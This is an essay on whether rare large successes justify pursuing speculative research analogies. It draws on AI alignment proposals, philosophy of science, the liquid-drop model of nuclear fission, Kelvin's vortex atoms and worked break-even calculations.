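# Do rare large successes justify pursuing speculative analogies that mostly fail?

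## What is the argument for pursuing analogies that will mostly fail?

An analogy is a comparison that highlights ways in which two things or systems seem alike. Researchers use analogies to find ideas as well as to explain them. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, credited analogy with every discovery that was not an accident. A speculative analogy compares a well-studied system with a poorly understood one to suggest ideas, when there is not yet good evidence that the two are alike in the way that matters. Most speculative analogies probably fail, and the people who defend them tend to admit it. They argue that the few successes will be valuable enough to justify the effort put into the rest.

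Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, make this argument openly. Part of their field concerns systems that do not exist yet, so they cannot collect data on them. They can instead study evolution, brains or human institutions, which already show adaptation and goal-directed behaviour, and ask what carries over.

In December 2021 the organisers of a new summer fellowship, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), proposed pairing scholars from other disciplines with alignment researchers to work on comparisons of this kind. They granted that it is hard to tell a deep analogy from a shallow one without a lot of work. But they argued that if a small fraction of the projects grew into fruitful research agendas (connected sets of questions and methods that one or more researchers follow over years),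 those successes would make up for many failures.

Four months later, Adam Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) made the same argument more bluntly. Shimi, who wrote the essay as part of his work at the alignment start-up Conjecture, says he would not bet on any current alignment proposal. He then explains his doubts about seven of them and asks for more work on all seven. His reasons are mostly historical. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted the observations less well than Ptolemy's did, and computer science grew out of an arid dispute about the foundations of mathematics. The title borrows from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Shimi concludes that researchers should try "weird analogies and connections" and keep reworking them, while recognising that "most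 of this will be garbage".

Some of his readers were unconvinced. One guessed that many bad ideas had looked bad from the start, and asked what the ideas that turned out well had in common at the time. It is fair to ask this of any list of odd ideas that succeeded, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that failed. A narrower objection in the comments was that many odd ideas in history ended up solving some important problem, but alignment researchers need ideas that solve alignment.

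### Three ways an analogy can turn out

"Failure" can mean two different outcomes, which an everyday example helps to separate. Suppose a woman who has driven cars for twenty years steers a small motorboat for the first time and thinks of it as a kind of car. The car is the *source* of her analogy, the system she knows well, and the boat is the *target*, the system she wants to understand.

A driver bringing a boat in to dock remembers that a car on ice keeps sliding after she lifts her foot off the accelerator, so she cuts the engine early. Boats and cars on ice slow down for different reasons, but cutting the engine early still helps her dock. An analogy like this is *fruitful*: it leads to a useful result, method or question, whether or not the comparison is accurate. She also spends an hour looking for the boat's equivalent of fifth gear, which doesn't exist. That analogy is *sterile*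 because it took effort and produced nothing useful, though it did no further harm.

Then she steers away from the dock as she would steer a car out of a parking space, expecting the back to follow the front. But a boat's stern swings outwards in a turn, so hers hits the dock. If she had never thought of cars, she might have asked somebody how boats turn. In the same way, a *misleading* analogy leaves research worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

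### The argument in steps

Neither Shimi nor the fellowship's organisers wrote their case out as a list of premises. Put that way, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Payoffs are skewed: a few analogies supply most of the total value, so the typical analogy is worth far less than the average.
2. Nobody can pick out the successes in advance.
3. Failures are cheap.
4. Failures do no lasting harm.
5. Therefore researchers should pursue many speculative analogies, even though most will fail.

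All four premises are claims about how research goes, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

Testing whether payoffs are skewed requires records of what many projects returned, including the failures, so famous successes alone cannot settle the question. The success rate (also called the base rate), which is the share of pursued analogies that prove fruitful, also matters. If it is low enough, even a very large success will not make up for the failures. Success may also be impossible. Another of Shimi's commenters pointed to open problems that turned out to have no solution, such as finding a general formula in radicals for equations of the fifth degree, and suggested that a sensible portfolio of research would include some attempts to prove that alignment is impossible.

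The premise that nobody can pick winners is easier to check, at least in principle. Researchers could ask experts to rank proposals at the outset and later compare the rankings with the results. If the predictions were good, researchers should back the top of the list and drop the rest. The more believable version of the premise is that experts can rule out the hopeless cases but cannot rank what remains. Nobody seems to hold the extreme version, in which every analogy has the same chance of success. One commenter, for example, agreed that a solution to alignment will not come from the marketing programme for Oreos.

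To judge whether failed analogies use few resources, we need to know how much time and money went into them and how soon people stopped. Much depends on whether failures end at a *first look*, a short examination that takes few resources and decides whether an analogy gets more effort. We also have to count the *opportunity cost*, the value of the best thing the same people could have done instead. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on the "economy of research" of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which hypotheses are very numerous and checking any one of them takes a great deal of time, energy and money.

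A failure is less wasteful if it teaches something. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at which physicists expected to learn a lot whether their experiments found the Higgs boson or excluded it. Researchers who pursue a speculative analogy can seldom count on learning much if it fails. They may learn only that two things were less alike than they had hoped.

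The premise about lasting harm needs historical evidence of *conceptual lock-in*, in which a framing persists in a field's vocabulary, questions and training after the reasons for it have weakened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an unproductive analogy can take root in this way and lead researchers to construct data that fit it. The fellowship's organisers also conceded that shallow analogies could confuse people. Lock-in is difficult to measure, since one would have to know how the field would have done with some other framing, or with none.

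The premise that nobody can tell good analogies from bad ones at the start is in some tension with the premise that bad ones take little time or money to rule out. If nobody can tell at the start, it is not obvious why anybody should be able to tell after a week. And if a first look does expose the bad ones quickly, it is itself a way of picking successes that takes few resources. So the argument works best for analogies whose prospects are obscure at first but become clear soon after work begins. How many speculative analogies are like this is an empirical question, and much of the argument's force depends on the answer.

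### Where an analogy leaves room for research

The philosopher Mary Hesse (1924–2016), who taught at Cambridge, gave the standard account of what there is to investigate in an analogy. In her *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) she sets the features of source and target side by side. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces, compares the Earth with the moon from the standpoint of somebody wondering whether people live there:

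| Part of the analogy | Earth (source) | Moon (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | spherical | spherical |
| Negative | atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| Neutral | humans | ? |

The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. John Maynard Keynes used these terms in 1921. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

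Filling in the first two rows teaches a researcher nothing new about the moon, because she must already know the relevant facts about it. The neutral row pairs something known about the source with something unknown about the target, which gives her a question she might not otherwise have asked. Jardine (2018), in *Mary Brenda Hesse*, notes that Hesse stressed this use of neutral analogies as a basis for further investigation. Hesse's reason, in a remark reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, is that more is known about the analogue than about the subject of the theory, so one can extend the theory by extending the analogy. As the work goes on, researchers move items from the neutral row to one of the other two. Once the neutral row is empty, the analogy may still be useful for teaching, but researchers can no longer draw new questions from it.

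An analogy usually transfers a pattern of relations rather than a surface likeness. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. A boat does not look much like a car on ice, but both keep moving after the power stops, and the driver needed only that relation.

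Hesse also set conditions for a good argument from analogy. The similarities must include observable ones, the relations within each column must be causal, and the known differences must not include any essential feature of the source. The argument for people on the moon fails the last condition, since humans need air, which the moon lacks. Someone could make this first check in a minute, without a telescope. But her conditions are meant for judging whether an analogy supports a conclusion, not for deciding what to investigate.

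### Working on an idea without believing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished the "context of pursuit", in which a scientist works on an idea to see where it leads, from the "context of acceptance", in which the scientist believes the idea or relies on it. Duerr and Fischer follow Peter Achinstein in describing pursuit, which includes formulating a hypothesis precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. On this description, a scientist can pursue a hypothesis without believing it or even thinking it probable.

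In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. He had seen that before only with morphine, which meperidine resembled chemically. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed this. The likeness to morphine gave him a reason to run the tests, but doctors didn't have a reason to rely on the drug until the results were in.

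When people run the two attitudes together, they can argue for years without addressing each other's points. The philosopher Frank Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, thinks this happened in physics. String theorists hold that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, an idea that might unite gravity with the other forces. Testing it directly would take energies several orders of magnitude higher than any existing accelerator can reach. Critics such as Lee Smolin and Peter Woit attributed the theory's popularity to groupthink and careerism. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that string theorists had adopted a new and legitimate way of assessing theories without experiments.

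Cabrera finds that both sides confuse believing a theory with working on it. Woit is surprised that leading theorists do not treat string theory's lack of predictions as a reason to give up and instead choose to believe the theory is true, as though these were the only options. Dawid writes of physicists' "trust" in the theory and of its "viability", which could mean either that it is probably true or that it deserves more work. If Dawid means the first, Cabrera argues, he attributes to string theorists a confidence that most of them would disown. If he means the second, there has been no revolution in method, because scientists never had an agreed method for deciding what to work on.

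The diagnosis is persuasive, but it probably does not apply to everyone. Cabrera's footnotes record that at a conference in Munich Dawid described his arguments as reasons to believe, and that the string theorist Joseph Polchinski once put the theory's probability at 98.5%, though he added that the figure was beside the point. Some of the quarrel was evidently a real disagreement about belief. Cabrera also uses "acceptance" for the working commitment that goes with pursuit, whereas Laudan used it for belief. Here it has Laudan's meaning, extended to include reliance.

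Shimi supports pursuing the proposals on his list without accepting them. For instance, he doubts that anybody will build brain-like AI before other kinds of advanced AI. Yet he wants more of Steve Byrnes's research, which uses neuroscience to think about how brain-like AI might go wrong, because Byrnes has found a robust way to carry results from neuroscience to AI.

So people who argue for pursuing many analogies need not claim that an analogy is evidence for its conclusion. John Stuart Mill did claim this, holding that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability, and Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". The argument needs only a more modest view, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a good analogy gets a hypothesis past an initial screening and makes it worth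 investigating further. Duerr and Fischer point out that analogical reasoning is a legitimate basis for choosing what to explore, even though it is a weak basis for accepting a theory.

Cabrera argues that scientists can pursue an idea without hoping that it is true, so pursuit is not just belief with a lower bar. They often knowingly work with falsehoods, such as models of heat uptake in which the ocean is infinitely deep. He adds that whether an idea is worth pursuing also depends on feasibility and the resources required, which have no bearing on its truth. A theory whose equations took ten million years to write down would not be worth anyone's time. For speculative analogies, then, what matters is the chance that the work will yield something useful with a reasonable amount of resources. That chance can be higher for an analogy that is probably wrong than for one that is probably right.

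## How can an analogy help research if it is wrong?

The case for speculative analogies depends on at least some inaccurate ones paying off, and it is not obvious how they could. Rune Nyrup, in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei* (2020), looks for an answer in nuclear physics. Physicists in the 1930s treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, although none of them thought it was one, and the comparison eventually helped explain how a uranium nucleus splits in two.

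### From water drops to nuclear fission

George Gamow, a Russian doctoral student visiting Western Europe, proposed the liquid-drop model of the nucleus in 1928. He pictured the nucleus as a cluster of alpha particles, the helium nuclei that some radioactive elements emit, held together by surface tension. He wanted to explain the mass defect, the small amount by which a nucleus weighs less than its separate parts, which corresponds to the energy that binds them. His curve of mass defects had about the right shape, but his numbers were reasonably accurate only for the lighter elements. He tried adding the electrons that physicists then believed to be inside nuclei, but ran into a theoretical problem he could not solve, and by the summer of 1930 he had begun to turn to other work.

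Other physicists kept working with the drop model. Ernest Rutherford called it "admittedly imperfect and speculative" but valued it as the first attempt to interpret the mass-defect curve. After the discovery of the neutron in 1932, Werner Heisenberg and Carl von Weizsäcker changed the particles in the model to get a better curve. Niels Bohr and his colleagues pictured a nucleus hit by a neutron as a drop that heats up and then "evaporates" particles.

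What they borrowed from the physics of liquids is short enough to write down. Neighbouring molecules pull equally from all sides on a molecule deep inside a drop, but they pull a molecule at the surface inwards. A drop therefore has an energy proportional to its surface area, and it settles into a sphere because a sphere has the least surface. A nucleus with A particles (protons and neutrons together) has a volume proportional to A, so its surface is proportional to A^(2/3). Unlike a water drop, it also carries a large electric charge. Its Z protons repel each other, with an energy that grows as Z² and shrinks as the radius increases. That gives two formulas, with constants a and c:

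surface energy = a × A^(2/3)

electrical energy = c × Z² / A^(1/3)

Physicists fitted both constants to measurements on nuclei and took only the form of the surface term from the theory of drops.

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium. Uranium has 92 protons and barium has 56. Physicists had only seen nuclei emit particles with one or two charges, and had good reasons to think a nucleus could not lose dozens of charges at once.

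In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch proposed that the uranium nucleus had divided. The particles in a nucleus are closely packed and exchange energy strongly, so they should move together somewhat like the liquid in a drop, which can split if it moves violently enough. Charge weakens a drop's surface tension. Meitner and Frisch estimated roughly that this tension would vanish in nuclei with about 100 protons, so uranium would have little to hold it in shape, and capturing a single neutron might be enough to divide it. They calculated from the size and charge of the nucleus that the two halves would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts. The difference in mass between uranium and the middle-weight elements could supply about that much energy. They also drew conclusions that others could check. If one fragment was barium, the other had to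 be krypton, and several substances that researchers had taken for new elements heavier than uranium were probably lighter ones.

Later that year Bohr and Wheeler (1939), in *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission*, worked out where the limit lies. Suppose something stretches a round drop slightly, so that its ends move outwards by a small fraction α of the radius. The surface grows, which raises the surface energy by 2α²/5 of its original value. The charges move further apart, which lowers the electrical energy by α²/5 of its original value. The total energy changes by

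(α²/5) × (2 × surface energy − electrical energy)

While this is positive, stretching takes energy and the drop springs back. Once the electrical energy reaches twice the surface energy, the slightest stretch starts to split the drop. The two formulas show that this happens when Z²/A reaches 2a/c. Bohr and John Wheeler found that this limit was 17 per cent above the value for ordinary uranium, which is 92²/238, or about 35.6, so uranium holds together but is close to the limit.

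The comparison was still wrong in important ways. John Norton's 2011 draft chapter *Analogy* reproduces a list of them from a textbook by John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf. Molecules in a liquid repel each other when they get too close, and Blatt and Weisskopf knew of no similar limit for the particles in a nucleus. Molecules also have fairly definite positions and obey classical mechanics, while protons and neutrons obey quantum mechanics and have wavelengths about as long as the distances between them. Blatt and Weisskopf suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial". When they used it to calculate the energy levels of excited nuclei, the levels were too far apart, although the analogy gave a good value for the fission limit.

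The drop analogy did not lead anyone to predict fission, either. Bohr had expected that a nucleus, if hit harder and harder, would lose one particle, then several, and finally explode. Two physicists thought of a drop dividing only after a surprising result in chemistry, ten years after Gamow's proposal. Anyone judging the analogy by its results in the summer of 1930 would have seen a curve of the right shape but mostly wrong numbers, and Gamow himself was losing interest.

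### Plausibility, unification and borrowed methods

Nyrup asks why it was reasonable to spend time on this model in 1930, when physicists could have tried mathematics unrelated to drops. One possible answer is Paul Bartha's view that a good analogy makes a hypothesis plausible. Like Hesse, he requires that features of the source depend on one another and that no known difference rules out the same dependence in the target, but he does not require the dependence to be causal. In a drop, attraction between neighbours produces surface tension. The particles in a nucleus also seemed to attract each other at short range, and no known fact excluded a similar effect. Bartha holds that a hypothesis that passes this test has some evidence behind it and an appreciable chance of being true.

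Nyrup has two main doubts about this. It is not clear that physicists in 1930 thought the drop model much more probable than its many possible rivals. And, as Cabrera also argues, probability is not all that matters for pursuit. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, he writes the expected value of pursuing a hypothesis H roughly as follows:

value of pursuing H = P(H is true) × (expected value of where the work leaves us if H is true) + P(H is false) × (expected value of where it leaves us if H is false) − cost

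Researchers may end up accepting H, rejecting it or remaining undecided, and they may accept or reject it by mistake. An analogy can give them a reason to pursue H by changing any part of this sum. It might make the answer more interesting, make the work require fewer resources or make the evidence more reliable.

A hypothesis can be less worth testing when it is more likely to be true. Suppose that learning whether H is true is worth 10 units either way, and that the available test has a 90 per cent chance of showing that H is false if it is, but only a 10 per cent chance of confirming H if it is true. Assume also that the test never gives a wrong result and has no cost. If H has a 50 per cent chance of being true, testing it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 units. If H has only a 20 per cent chance, testing it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.4 units. Testing is worth more in the second case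 because the test is more likely to settle whether H is true.

Bartha says that a plausible hypothesis is normally worth investigating, provided the investigation is feasible and valuable enough. He treats feasibility and value as extra information to consider after using the analogy to establish plausibility. Nyrup objects that the analogy itself may change how feasible or valuable the investigation is.

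Analogies may also help by pointing to theories that could unify separate parts of science. The physicist and philosopher Norman Campbell defended them on roughly these grounds in 1920. If a gas is a crowd of tiny billiard balls, then one set of mechanical laws covers both heat and motion. Campbell thought such theories were more likely to be false than cautious generalisations from observation, but valuable enough to be worth the risk. Nyrup finds this argument convincing for the billiard balls and for the nineteenth-century view of light as waves in a mechanical medium. The argument doesn't fit the liquid drop model of the nucleus, because nobody who worked on the model was promising a single theory of water and nuclei, and the explanations for the two were clearly going to be very different.

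Nyrup argues that the analogy let physicists apply a well-understood way of modelling to a new domain. This saved time, because adapting existing equations is usually easier than inventing new ones. Physicists had already worked out how a drop oscillates, for example. It also made any success more informative, because explaining something with a model requires understanding the model, and physicists already understood drops.

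On this account, Gamow and his successors were pursuing the hypothesis that modelling a nucleus like a drop would explain certain facts, such as the mass-defect curve and, later, fission. This differs from the hypothesis that a nucleus is like a drop, and it can be true even if that hypothesis is mostly false. An inaccurate analogy can therefore help research without luck or paradox, provided that researchers don't borrow the inaccurate parts.

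Campbell would have disagreed that looking for analogies saves work. He thought it only adds work, because it is easy to find a theory that fits the known laws and much harder to find one that also displays an analogy. Nyrup replies that researchers with too many hypotheses may welcome a restriction if it leaves them with better ones.

Nyrup is probably right that borrowed methods explain this case better than the alternatives do, but the analogy's plausibility still matters somewhat. Physicists understood springs, crystals and planetary orbits at least as well as they understood drops, so something must have made drops seem a better source of methods. Meitner and Frisch mention close packing and strong energy exchange. These similarities made the borrowed equations more likely to work, but did not make it more likely that a nucleus was a liquid. Nyrup used this case to test other people's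 accounts, but it is a single case and it turned out unusually well.

### What the source has to offer

If the benefit comes from borrowed methods, an analogy is more useful when its source has developed methods that researchers can apply to the target. A vivid comparison without such methods deserves little time. Before putting much effort into an analogy, a researcher can ask what people already know how to calculate, measure or build in the source but not yet in the target. This question is easy to consider early because it is mostly about the source, which people have already studied.

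In the 1890s the American astronomer Percival Lowell argued that the lines Giovanni Schiaparelli had reported on Mars were artificial canals. No such canals exist. The comparison was easy to grasp, but knowing how people dig canals on Earth did not give astronomers a better way to study faint lines through a telescope. They needed better observations of Mars to settle the matter, and would have needed them even without the analogy.

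But good methods do not guarantee success. Luca Molinari spends most of *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization* (2026) on a failure that had excellent mathematics behind it. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a vortex in a frictionless fluid never loses its strength. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw how long smoke rings lasted in experiments by his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait. In 1867 he proposed that atoms were vortex rings in the ether, a fluid that physicists supposed to fill all space. The idea was attractive because atoms also seemed to last forever.

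Molinari argues that analogies like this one fail when researchers remove a simplification the comparison depended on. Galileo gave an elementary example. A large animal's bones could be scaled-up copies of a small animal's only if weight didn't matter. Because weight grows faster than the strength of a bone, the larger bones have to be disproportionately thick. Kelvin's rings were stable only if their cores were vanishingly thin. With cores of realistic thickness, small disturbances almost always grow until they destroy the ring. Kelvin never fully proved this, but by the late 1880s he was convinced that his atoms would not last.

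For Molinari, whether such a breakdown makes a model useless depends on the model's purpose and how accurate its answers need to be. The liquid drop model could describe excited nuclei badly and still be useful for studying fission. Kelvin's model had to explain why atoms are permanent, which it could not do if its atoms soon fell apart.

Even so, Tait's classification of the knots that vortices could form anticipated parts of modern knot theory, and the research considerably advanced the study of vortices in fluids. The analogy was therefore fruitful by the broad definition, though it did very little to help chemists understand atoms. But its elegant mathematics and a shortage of rival theories helped to keep the theory respectable for more than a decade after Kelvin had recognised the problem.

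### Norton's objection

All of this assumes that one can say something general about good analogies, which Norton disputes in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He argues that no pattern of argument separates good inferences by analogy from bad ones, and that an inference is always justified by some fact about the particular case. Heat resembles a fluid because it flows from where there is more of it to where there is less, and light resembles sound because both are waves. Both analogies looked strong, and physicists needed further facts to see that heat is not a substance and that light needs no medium. Hesse and Bartha added conditions to exclude such failures, but Norton argues that no list of conditions will ever be long enough.

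The draft chapter illustrates this with Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and merge with it. He compared this with sunrise on Earth, where light strikes the peaks before the plains, and calculated that the highest lunar mountains rose about four miles. His inference depended on the moving dark patches being shadows cast by straight rays of light, and the Earth was just a familiar example. Norton observes that Galileo could equally have thought of a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face.

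Norton reads the liquid drop analogy in the same way. Blatt and Weisskopf listed the likenesses and unlikenesses, but they tested the model by calculating what it implied and comparing that with measurements, not by weighing one list against the other. Their tests could support a fairly limited factual claim, that the energy of a nucleus includes a surface term proportional to A^(2/3) and that its oscillations match those of a suitable drop. The excited states showed that even the part about oscillations was only partly right.

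This is a serious objection to accepting a conclusion because an analogy has the right form, but a much weaker objection to pursuing the analogy. Norton allows researchers to conjecture that two systems share some property and then investigate whether they do, as Gamow's successors did. If anything, he gives them more reason to investigate, since he thinks only further facts can settle how good an analogy is.

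Another of his examples shows that investigating a poor analogy can be useful. Boiler designers need to know how fast hot gas loses heat as it flows through a tube, which is hard to measure. They can measure friction in the tube much more easily, from the drop in pressure. The Reynolds analogy treats the loss of heat and the loss of momentum through friction as the same process, so engineers can calculate the heat loss from the friction. Tests showed that this is roughly true for gases in turbulent flow but false for liquids and for smooth flow, so engineers measured where it held and looked for better versions.

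Norton's argument counts against any general formula for ranking analogies before work starts, including the question about borrowed methods. Kelvin's vortices would have passed that test easily. It can help weed out comparisons like Lowell's, but judging the rest requires knowing a good deal about both systems.

### When speculation is productive

In *Science & Speculation*, Adrian Currie (2021) defines a speculation by its purpose, whereas philosophers usually define it by its lack of evidence. For Currie, a hypothesis is speculative when it is meant to be productive: to open up new research, serve as temporary scaffolding for an experiment or theory, show that something is possible, or connect separate pieces of knowledge. Whether it is a good speculation then depends on how well it serves its particular purpose in the scientists' circumstances.

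Evidence matters more for some of these jobs than for others. When critics say that a trait could not have evolved in small steps, a biologist can answer by describing one possible series of steps, even if the trait evolved another way. But suppose a palaeontologist suggests that an animal died out because grassland replaced its forest. This explanation connects what she knows about the animal with what she knows about the climate and plants of the time, but it is of little use if the evidence is against it.

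Currie also distinguishes the complaints people make when they dismiss an idea as speculation. Some are fair, such as when a scientist presents a guess as an established result or offers a speculation that only repeats what everybody already thinks. Currie cites a Smithsonian exhibit of *Tyrannosaurus* fighting *Triceratops*, which the philosopher Derek Turner criticised because there is no evidence that such fights took place and people simply like to watch single combat. Speculative analogies run a similar risk, since they start from something familiar. It is not fair to complain that an idea lacks evidence if it was meant to do a job that does not need any. Currie regrets that scientists have far fewer explicit standards for speculating than for testing, though he suspects that many work with unstated ones.

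His account allows for false hypotheses, but he doubts that hypotheses known to be false are often productive in practice. The liquid-drop analogy is a weak counterexample because, although physicists knew that a nucleus was not a drop of water, in 1930 they did not know whether the equations for drops would work for it.

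## How low can the success rate be before the bet stops paying?

The liquid drop analogy was worth the effort for the physicists who worked on it, but one success isn't enough to show that looking for such analogies is worthwhile overall. That depends on how many fail, what resources the failures use and how valuable a success is. Peirce began working on this kind of calculation in 1879, in a short note on the economy of research. He asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy. Wible (*Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, 1994) describes the note as an economic model for selecting research projects, and thinks it has a claim to be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

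Peirce advised working on whichever problem would yield the most useful knowledge for a little more effort, and switching when another would yield more. He expected early work on a subject to yield the most for the effort. He wrote that when chemistry was young, William Wollaston made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, while a thousand chemists in Peirce's day had elaborate equipment and could not find anything as interesting.

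### Cheap tests of unlikely ideas

Peirce advised in his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) that researchers test a hypothesis they can check in two or three days before one that would take a month, even if the quicker one seems a good deal less likely. He put little weight on how likely a hypothesis seems beforehand, because such judgements are mostly subjective.

Peirce made an exception for extreme cases, where solid evidence counts against an idea. He would tell a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." Even then, the improbability mattered to him only because it made the test a poor use of time.

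Testing an unlikely idea can also help researchers find better ones. Peirce's example was the decipherment of cuneiform, in which scholars took up one or two hypotheses that nobody thought likely and soon refuted them, which helped greatly. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017) recounts that Peirce compared this with the game of twenty questions, where a good question narrows the field whatever the answer is. A failed analogy seldom narrows the field like this, because learning that a market is a poor model for some system gives little evidence about whether an ant colony would be a better one.

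But Peirce argued in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901) that unless people have some power of guessing right, they would often do better to give up, since they can examine only a tiny part of what is possible. Defenders of speculative analogies depend on a similar power. They have in mind analogies that occurred to somebody who knew both subjects. If researchers paired systems at random, even a success rate of 2 per cent would be very surprising.

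### The break-even rule

Nyrup's thesis bases his formula for the value of pursuing a hypothesis on Peirce's economy of research. A bet on a speculative analogy can do with a simpler formula, which need not separate the cases where the hypothesis is true from those where it is false. Let p be the chance that it proves fruitful, V the value of a success and c the cost of a try. If a failure yields nothing, the bet is worth making when

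p × V > c

The bet breaks even when the success rate is c/V, where c is the research time a try takes and V is the value of a success in the same units. If a try takes 24 months of one researcher's time and a success is worth 200 months of that time, the break-even rate is 24/200, or 12 per cent.

This rule requires measuring knowledge and the resources used to gain it on the same scale, and Nyrup is not sure that this is possible. He considers subtracting the resources used from the value and dividing the value by the resources used, but leans towards fixing a budget and looking for the most valuable set of hypotheses it can cover. Measuring V in researcher-months avoids some of the difficulty. A success is worth 200 researcher-months if researchers in the field would give up 200 researcher-months of ordinary work to have it.

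Measuring V and c in months of ordinary research also accounts for the usual opportunity cost. Nyrup distinguishes work that is better than doing nothing from work that is part of the best available use of people's time. On this scale, an analogy that breaks even has done as well as the research it displaced. The scale does not account for deadlines, which can make some months worth much more than others.

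Nyrup also warns that mathematical precision can misrepresent what are usually rough guesses. The numbers in the following example are all invented, and the example is meant to show which of them matter.

### A hundred analogies

Suppose a field has 100 speculative analogies. Only two are fruitful, and nobody knows which two. Each fruitful analogy is worth 200 researcher-months. Developing an analogy fully takes 24 researcher-months, and a first look takes one.

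If researchers take a first look at all 100 and then develop every one regardless, they spend 100 + 2,400 = 2,500 researcher-months. The two successes return 400, so the field loses 2,100.

Now suppose they develop only the analogies that pass the first look, and that 90 per cent of the fruitful analogies and 10 per cent of the sterile ones pass. On average, 1.8 fruitful and 9.8 sterile analogies pass, or 11.6 in all. Developing them takes 278.4 researcher-months, which brings the total to 378.4. The return is 1.8 × 200 = 360, so the field almost breaks even.

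If only 5 per cent of the sterile analogies pass the first look, researchers develop 4.9 of them instead of 9.8. The cost falls to 260.8 while the return stays at 360, so the field gains 99.2.

| What researchers develop | Cost | Return | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,500 | 400 | −2,100 |
| What passes a first look that lets through 90% of fruitful and 10% of sterile analogies | 378.4 | 360 | −18.4 |
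| What passes a first look that lets through 90% of fruitful and 5% of sterile analogies | 260.8 | 360 | +99.2 |

The payoffs are equally skewed in all three rows, with 98 analogies worth nothing and two worth a great deal. The results differ because the first look separates the two groups better in some rows than in others. Skew has no effect on the top row, because the break-even rule depends only on the average. The field would lose the same 2,100 if a single analogy were worth 400, or if all 100 were worth 4 each.

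The same reasoning gives a more general limit on the success rate. Suppose the first look passes a share s of fruitful analogies and a share f of sterile ones. A programme pays if, for each analogy it considers,

p × s × (V − 24) − (1 − p) × f × 24 > 1

The left-hand side is the expected gain from developing fruitful analogies minus the expected waste on sterile ones, and the 1 on the right is the cost of the first look. With s at 90 per cent and V at 200, the success rate has to be at least 2.1 per cent if a tenth of sterile analogies get through, and 1.4 per cent if a twentieth do. If the first look caught every sterile analogy, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent, roughly a twentieth of the 12 per cent needed without a first look. It would still be above zero because the first look at each analogy has a cost.

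If the first look let through 5 per cent of sterile analogies instead of 10, the field would save 117.6 researcher-months across the 100 analogies, so the improvement would be worth up to about 1.2 extra months on each first look. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer (2026) draws on Peirce to argue that signal clarity, precision and experimental simplicity are signs of an experiment worth doing. The same qualities seem desirable in a first look, because a clear signal makes it easier to tell sterile analogies from the rest and a simple test takes less time.

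A stricter first look can reduce the gain. A very demanding one might pass only 1 per cent of sterile analogies but also reject half of the fruitful ones. The cost would fall to about 147.5 and the return to 200, for a gain of 52.5, less than with the more lenient version. This danger is real because odd ideas often look bad at the start, and it remains the strongest argument for tolerance after these calculations.

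The result is also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With the better first look, finding one fruitful analogy in the hundred instead of two would turn the gain of 99.2 into a loss of 60.4, while finding three would raise the gain to 258.8. But only a long record can distinguish these success rates. If each analogy independently had a 3 per cent chance of being fruitful, a set of 100 would contain at most one success about a fifth of the time. A field could easily abandon a profitable programme after a run of bad luck, or continue an unprofitable one after an early success.

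The size of the programme matters for a similar reason. Someone who examines ten analogies, each with a 2 per cent chance of being fruitful, has an 82 per cent chance of finding no fruitful ones. A large programme has the same average return per analogy but is less likely to find nothing, so a funder has more reason than an individual researcher to accept a low success rate.

The calculation so far assumes that failures have no value. If each failed analogy that researchers developed taught them something worth two researcher-months, the 9.8 failures in the middle row would add 19.6 researcher-months, more than the shortfall of 18.4. But a single misleading analogy that wasted 100 researcher-months through lock-in would cancel the gain in the bottom row.

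### When only the best result counts

The example adds the successes together, which makes sense if they solve different problems. But sometimes two analogies suggest methods for the same job, and researchers will use only the better one. In that case skew does favour trying many things.

Suppose the value of each try is a random draw, and only the highest draw counts. With an exponential distribution whose average is 1, fewer than one draw in 20,000 exceeds 10. The expected value of the best of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is about 2.9 for ten draws and 5.2 for a hundred.

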